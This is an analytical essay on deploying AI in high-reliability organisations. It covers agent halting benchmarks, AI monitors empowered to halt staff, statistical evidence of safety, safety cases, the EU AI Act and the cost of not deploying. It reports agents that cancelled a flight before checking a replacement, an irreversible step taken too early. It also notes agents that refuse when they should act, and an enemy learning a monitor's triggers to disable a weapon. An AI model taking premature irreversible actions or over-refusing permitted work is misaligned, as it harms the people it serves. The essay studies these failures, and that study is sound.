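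*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents hold back when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. In the other, a single change, such as conflicting evidence or a broken tool, means it should refuse or ask a question. An agent had to handle both versions correctly to score, so one that always acted or always refused would get zero. The best of 17 models succeeded on 59.5 per cent of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50 per cent. A model's skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to its skill at stopping.

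Some agents stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the first flight before finding that the next had no suitable seat. They were right to report the problem, but by then the traveller had no ticket. An organisation that gives AI the power to halt should therefore test whether the AI halts before the irreversible step, and include some cases in which it should carry on.

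### Halting because of the staff

Dietterich's most ambitious proposal is that AI should watch its human colleagues for overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention, "bullheadedness" and hubris, and be "empowered to halt operations" when it detects them. He expects this to become possible as AI improves, but names no system that can do it.

Several accidents support a narrower version of this idea. The crew of the *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending while Aegis showed it climbing, and software could have flagged the contradiction without judging anybody's character. At Knight Capital, a program could have checked whether anyone had opened the 97 error messages. The camera system that Uber introduced after the Tempe crash detected when a driver looked away. This is also the kind of monitoring proposed in the slides, where AI would detect communication failures and misunderstandings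 within the team.

However, a contradiction between the instruments and the crew's judgement does not show which is wrong. Software that compared the two would also have flagged Stanislav Petrov, who was right to disbelieve the warning of five American missiles. The software should therefore prompt a second look when it finds a contradiction. It should do the same when it detects stubbornness, because high-reliability organisations need people who keep objecting when their colleagues have made up their minds.

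Complacency is harder to detect because, after a quiet shift, managers cannot easily tell whether staff were careful or lucky. Developers would therefore have few reliable examples for training or testing a detector. Planting errors would help, because the share that staff catch measures their attention more directly than their tone of voice or posture does.

As with face recognition, even a good detector would raise many false alarms if dangerous complacency is rare. Suppose a control room has 1,000 shifts a year and its staff are dangerously complacent in 10 of them. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those shifts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would halt work about 29 times, about 20 of them mistakenly. That may be acceptable where a halt causes little disruption. Elsewhere, managers will be tempted to weaken the detector, just as Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking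 to avoid reacting to false alarms.

Monitoring could also discourage the open talk and reporting that high reliability depends on. If supervisors can use the recordings against staff, staff have a reason to say less or to talk out of range of the microphones, which would leave both the AI and their colleagues with less information. An organisation could reduce this risk by keeping the recordings away from managers who decide on pay and discipline, and by letting staff representatives inspect how it uses them. It should also watch for a sharp fall in voluntary reports after the monitoring begins.

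### Who may overrule the halt

An overconfident team on duty will probably overrule the AI if it can, but if nobody can overrule it, a software fault could keep a hospital or power station shut. A reasonable compromise is to let the halt take effect at once and have somebody outside the team, whom staff can reach within minutes, decide when work resumes. That person needs to see the evidence behind the halt, because they can't check a bare score such as "87 per cent complacent".

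The monitoring AI should not also decide what happens after a halt, because a suspicion is enough reason to stop work but not to choose a repair. Nor should it run on the same model as the AI that does the work. Kohli's results suggest that even a different model may miss the same errors, so a simple rule or an independent sensor could be a better monitor. In a war, an enemy who learned what triggers a halt could also use the monitor to disable a weapon without damaging it.

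### When stopping is dangerous

The more harm a halt would do, the more likely an accident should be before the AI calls one. If stopping would completely prevent the accident, halting does less harm on average when the probability of an accident exceeds the harm from stopping divided by the harm from the accident. The AI should therefore halt above a probability of 0.1 per cent if an accident would do 1,000 times as much harm as a stop, and above 10 per cent if it would do ten times as much.

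The right threshold for halting can change during a single task. Before a surgeon makes the first cut, a halt may mean a delay of a few minutes. Halfway through the operation, a halt could kill the patient, so the safe response might be to call another surgeon while the first continues. An AI with one fixed threshold for the whole operation would halt too rarely at the start or too often later.

The slides partly allow for this by having the AI abort the mission and switch to "a safe backup plan" when teamwork breaks down. But the plan has to be safe in the situation at hand. Cruise's car was following a standard backup plan when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. When the Patriots were ordered not to fire, this protected friendly aircraft but left the troops exposed to missiles.

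An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so software meant to stop the pilots from flying unsafely would have to take control or give it to someone else. Such a transfer can be dangerous. Air France Flight 447 crashed after its autopilot unexpectedly handed control to the crew. Until engineers and crews have rehearsed transfers in both directions, an AI monitor in the cockpit should be allowed to warn the pilots and alert people on the ground, but not to take over.

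## How to judge an organisation in advance, and the cost of refusing

An airline cannot learn how often real handovers between autopilot and crew go wrong by rehearsing them in a simulator, however many times it does so. Anyone who applies the reliability condition faces the same difficulty, because serious accidents are rare even in badly run organisations. A regulator can therefore learn very little from a short record without any.

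### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI system has a probability *p* of making a serious error in each case. The probability that it handles *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. When *p* is small, that limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 patients without a serious error, a hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To say that it is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 patients without a serious error.

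*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but its cars have been in fatal crashes.

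| What a company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its cars are no worse than human drivers, if they have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| They are better than human drivers, if their true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

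Small improvements are the hardest to prove. The formula behind the last row implies that a company whose cars halved the death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles to show that they were better than human drivers, while one whose cars cut it by a tenth would need about 51 billion. A hundred test cars would take more than 2,300 years to drive 51 billion miles, a distance that all American drivers together cover in about a week.

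Two safety engineers disagreed in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025 about how well this work has aged. Koopman (2025) called it dated. Besides his objection about software updates, he pointed out that changes in the surroundings can also invalidate the miles already driven, and that companies can choose a flattering human rate for comparison. Ladkin (2025) replied that the calculations still hold, and complained only that the report ignored two much older aerospace papers with the same conclusion. Their views are closer than they sound, because Koopman's points make a record of miles weaker evidence, which is another reason to doubt that driving alone can prove a car safe.

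CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) describes a more optimistic view from Jonathan Slotkin, who compared Waymo's results with a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. The comparison is fair for injuries, which are common enough to count, but weaker for deaths, which are rarer. Waymo also keeps changing its software, while a drug's formula stays the same throughout a trial.

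A short test is enough to license a person because examiners already know a great deal about people. Somebody who can park and give way will almost certainly also recognise a person pushing a bicycle, which Uber's software in Tempe could not do consistently. RAND has pointed out in testimony that a road test could show that a self-driving car has basic driving skills, but not how safe it is. It is therefore fair to ask for hundreds of millions of miles of driving from a machine, but not from a person.

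### Disasters too rare to count

The disasters that most worry Dietterich and Perrow are rarer than road deaths. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. To show this from its record alone, an airline would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in more than sixty years. Dividing 3 by 60 gives 0.05, so that record is compatible with a chance of nearly 5 per cent every year.

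An organisation's track record is even weaker evidence about correlated failures, which affect many cases at once. A robotaxi company may have driven 100 million miles but been through only one citywide blackout.

This worsens the circularity in the stricter versions of Dietterich's rule, because an organisation needs operating experience both to become reliable and to prove that it is. Read literally, the assurance version would have kept every new technology out of use, including those run so well by the organisations the Berkeley group studied.

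### Evidence without full deployment

Simulation is the cheapest way to get evidence before anybody is at risk. In an afternoon, engineers can simulate a pedestrian crossing a road in a thousand ways, and they can simulate a blackout every night. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought of. Perrow's normal accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw, so a simulation can reveal many faults but can't show that none remain.

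An organisation can also run the AI on real cases without letting it act, a practice often called shadow mode. The software records what it would have done while people do the work as before. A hospital could compare the software's diagnoses with the patients' later histories. Test drivers produce similar evidence when they take over from a self-driving car. Kalra and Paddock explain that engineers can work out afterwards what the car would have done. Shadow mode puts nobody at risk and uses real conditions, including ones that no simulator designer imagined. But when the software's choice differs from the person's, nobody sees what would have followed from the software's choice. Shadow mode also does not test the staff, because they are not yet relying on the software, and automation bias can appear only when they do.

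So at some point the organisation must let the system act, and it can use the 3/*n* rule to help decide how fast to expand. After *n* cases without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*. If the next stage has another *n* cases, the expected number of serious errors is probably no more than three, whether *n* is 300 or 300,000. If the next stage is ten times as large as all the previous ones combined, that limit rises to 30. The danger of each step thus depends on its size relative to what the organisation has already done, which is also the logic of the Navy's workup.

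Organisations can expand what a system may decide as well as how many cases it handles. Dietterich treats giving a machine autonomy as a form of trust, which requires the machine to serve the team's goals, keep the team informed, and return control when it can do neither. At each stage of expansion, an assessor could check whether the system keeps the team informed and returns control, for example by counting how often it handed a case back in time.

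Small stages cannot reveal failures that arise only at large scale, such as 1,500 stalled robotaxis holding up ambulances across a city. The arithmetic also holds only if the next cases resemble the last ones, so an organisation that moves to a new city or replaces the model should go back a few stages.

A safety case is a written argument, based on all this evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a police force using face recognition, the smaller claims might be that operators reject at least 90 per cent of planted false matches, that no officer seeks a warrant on a match alone, and that the force can switch the system off within a minute. An assessor can test each of these claims, but can't test a general claim that the force is highly reliable.

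A safety case is less trustworthy because the people who write it usually want permission to proceed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for over thirty years. Someone who did not write the safety case should therefore look for flaws in its argument and get credit for finding them.

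Inspectors can check whether the organisation does what its safety case describes, preferably through unannounced drills. A regulator can also grant a licence that it may later restrict or withdraw, as California did with Waymo's freeway rides. The organisation then gains experience while the regulator keeps the power to halt operations. This works when the first failure is bearable and somebody notices it. It would not work for a weapon that could start a war, because the regulator would be withdrawing the licence after the harm was done.

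Kalra and Paddock recommend rules designed to change as evidence arrives, with pilot studies, scheduled reviews by a safety board, and requirements based on what the board learns. They accept that uncertainty will remain, and suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability for the pilots. Combined with deployment in small stages, this nearly solves the problem of needing evidence from deployment before deploying. The organisation would need only enough evidence in advance to justify each stage.

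### What the European Union asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to regulate organisations that use high-risk AI, which it calls deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
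- monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately.

The Act includes several recognisable high-reliability practices. Its duty to suspend is a form of halt authority that applies on suspicion, as on a carrier deck. But the Act requires the parts of a reliable organisation without requiring evidence that they work. A deployer can appoint a trained overseer with full authority and never measure how many errors that person catches. Deployers also have no express duty to report near misses.

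Police who use retrospective face recognition to search for someone already suspected or convicted of a crime must get approval beforehand or within 48 hours, either from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to court review. They do not need this approval to identify a suspect for the first time based on verifiable facts about the crime, although searches of this kind have led to several wrongful arrests. Even then, police may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

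Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* gives the text of a further duty. Before deploying a system, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some financial firms must assess how it would affect people's fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to justify themselves in advance.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

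| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as face recognition by police | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems whose design has not changed significantly | Exempt |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The exemption for older systems is generous: a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. But an organisation can become unsafe while its software stays the same, for example by cutting its checking staff, even if the exemption may be fair to manufacturers. The amendment also weakened the duty to train staff. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that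 anyone reaches a particular level.

The Act has large gaps where errors can do the most damage. It excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as the Emerging Technology Observatory records. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out algorithmic trading, and separate vehicle laws govern most aspects of self-driving cars. The Act's duties on deployers directly cover only police face recognition among the four technologies whose errors have been hardest for organisations to handle.

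### What happens without the AI

Dietterich compares AI in a good organisation with AI in a bad one, but not with leaving the AI out altogether. Without it, tired, distracted or mistaken people often carry on as before. Human drivers killed more than 32,000 people on American roads in 2013. Kalra and Paddock cite official figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. Eyewitnesses helped to convict many of the Americans whom DNA evidence later cleared. If regulators hold a machine to a standard that the people it would replace have never met, they may keep the more dangerous option.

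This is a strong objection, and a fair test of it compares the harm to be expected with and without AI. Let *N* be the number of cases a year, *b* the rate of serious harm without AI, and *a* the rate of ordinary harm with it. Let *q* be the chance each year of a correlated failure and *C* the number of people it would harm. Finally, let *L* be the value of learning, meaning the future harm avoided because a year's use makes the system better. Deployment then reduces expected harm if

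*N* × *a* + *q* × *C* − *L* < *N* × *b*.

Suppose a group of hospitals fills a million prescriptions a year. Assume that staff working without AI seriously harm 1 patient in 10,000 by giving the wrong drug or dose, and that AI would cut this to 1 in 25,000. Assume too that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a faulty update gives the same wrong dose at every hospital. The update would harm 2,000 patients if staff took ten days to notice it, and 200 if they took one day. Finally, assume that a year's experience prevents harm to ten future patients.

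| Patients seriously harmed per year | No AI | AI, error noticed in ten days | AI, error noticed in one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Correlated failure | 0 | 2% × 2,000 = 40 | 2% × 200 = 4 |
| Value of learning | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected total | 100 | 70 | 34 |
| Chance of correlated failure at which AI stops being worthwhile | | 3.5% a year | 35% a year |

On these assumptions, even the slower hospitals should use the AI. But this holds only if the chance of a faulty update is below 3.5 per cent a year, and they would need about 84 years without one to show that from their record alone. The faster hospitals need to show only that the chance is below 35 per cent, which takes seven years. They also have the advantage that managers can measure how quickly staff notice an error. They can plant a wrong dose in a test system, or in a real one with a pharmacist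 waiting to intercept it, and see how long it goes unnoticed.

The example suggests a better reason for Dietterich's condition than the one he gives. An organisation can prove in advance that it would find and stop a rare failure quickly, even though nobody can prove that the failure will not happen. The stronger that proof, the less anybody needs to know how likely the failure is.

### RAND's case against waiting

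RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the best-known attempt to estimate the harm of refusing to deploy AI. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. These varied in how fast people bought self-driving cars, how fast the cars improved, how much more people drove and how safe ordinary cars became.

In one modelled future, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. They become 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators require the cars to be nearly perfect, so they go on sale in 2040 and spread a little faster. They save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer. Across the 500 futures modelled, early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most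 cases, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

The result depends heavily on the cars improving through use. If laboratories and small test fleets could improve them just as fast, early sales would be worth much less. The result also assumes that somebody can tell when the cars have become 10 per cent safer. Telling this from deaths would take the 51 billion miles calculated above, and Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted method for measuring safety. So one of her studies recommends a low threshold, but the other implies that nobody could tell from road deaths when a car had crossed it.

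Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies. If companies sold the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people, a bad crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, with the greatest loss of life of all. Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that he and his employers had no influence on the work.

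### What the totals leave out

A comparison of expected harm is only as good as its estimate of rare disasters, which people tend to leave out because they have no data on them. In RAND's two futures, for example, death rates fall steadily. A hacker or a faulty update that made a million cars swerve on the same morning would not show up in any past death rate per mile. In the prescription example, an analyst who had never seen a faulty update might put its chance at zero and report that the AI harms 30 patients a year, when the true figure for the slower hospitals is 70.

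A total also does not show who gets hurt. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple the risk to pedestrians. Total deaths would fall, but people who could not afford the ride would bear more risk so that those who could were safer. In his second example, deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He does not expect either to happen, but argues that almost nobody would accept the second outcome, so people must care about more than the total.

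Koopman would therefore set several minimum standards and require a system to meet all of them. Besides being no more dangerous than human drivers overall, the cars would have to obey traffic rules, drive defensively, and not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. The last standard can lead to more deaths. If a system would save 1,000 passengers and kill five more cyclists, a regulator who applied the standard rigidly would reject it, and 995 more people would die overall. Because the standard rules out only substantial increases, somebody has to decide how many extra deaths in one group are too many.

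He also notes that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic. If the cars cause 10 per cent fewer deaths per mile but people travel 15 per cent further, total deaths rise by about 3.5 per cent. RAND's model includes this extra driving, which a company leaves out when it reports only its crash rate per mile.

Finally, deployment can be hard to undo. A hospital that replaces its pharmacists with software saves their salaries, but within a few years it has nobody who could take over if the software proved dangerous. A deployment is only a trial if the organisation can reverse it, which requires keeping enough staff in practice to run the old system. That is expensive, and the hospitals in the example should subtract the cost from their savings before they decide.

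### Perrow's own test

Perrow faced the same choice in the last chapter of *Normal Accidents*. He compared technologies mainly by how great a catastrophe they could cause and how much it would cost to achieve the same ends by other means, and less by their reliability. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because he thought their risks outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would have restricted shipping and recombinant DNA research, and tolerated and improved most of the rest, including chemical plants, air travel, mining and cars.

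One advantage of the test over calculating expected harm is that nobody has to estimate the probability of an accident that nobody can foresee. It also distinguishes between uses of AI that the reliability condition groups together as high-risk. An autonomous weapon that hunts people could do enormous damage, and armies can easily keep a person in the loop instead. Software that checks prescriptions can do less damage, and more patients die every year without it. Perrow's approach would be to forbid the weapon, however good the organisation, and to accept the software while pressing the hospital to improve.

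Nuclear power shows the weakness of Perrow's approach. Even counting Chernobyl, it has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, which has killed mostly through air pollution. Perrow gave great weight to single disasters and much less to deaths that occur a few at a time, year after year. Someone who applied his test to AI could make the same mistake by rejecting a system for the disaster it might cause and overlooking the people who die because nobody used it.

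### If careful organisations hold back

An organisation that refuses to deploy AI until it can do so safely may lose the work to one that does not care about safety. Developers often use this argument to justify going ahead. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI soon reached its own agreement.

Whether a careful company is right to refuse work depends on how much of that work goes to less careful rivals. Suppose the careful company would cause one serious accident in every 100,000 jobs, and a careless rival would cause five. If the careful company refuses 100,000 jobs and the rival takes them all, the expected number of accidents rises from one to five. If the rival takes only a tenth of them and nobody does the rest, the expected number falls to half an accident. Refusing reduces accidents as long as the rival takes less than one-fifth of the jobs, which is the ratio of the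 two accident rates. If people do the remaining jobs without AI, their errors count too, and refusing looks worse.

Companies can easily abuse the argument that they should deploy because their rivals are careless, since most companies probably think they are careful. A company that makes this argument should be able to show that it is safer than its rivals, for instance by publishing how many planted errors its staff catch and how quickly it can halt the system. Without such evidence, two equally careless companies could each use the other as an excuse to deploy.

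Careful companies also have a selfish reason to want a rule that binds everybody, because the backlash Kalra describes would hurt the whole industry, whoever caused the crash. Requiring every company to hold a licence removes most of the advantage of being careless, at least within one country, and a company that already meets the standard loses little by it. Postponing the EU's duties has the opposite effect, because in the meantime a hospital or police force that trains its overseers and tests its checks bears costs that a less careful one avoids.

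No regulator has authority over both sides in a war, so a country that keeps people in control of its weapons may face an enemy that does not, and will be tempted to follow. An enemy's recklessness is a good reason to build defences that fire quickly, but those defences still have to be reliable, because an unreliable weapon also endangers the army that uses it, as the Patriot crews found when they shot down friendly aircraft.
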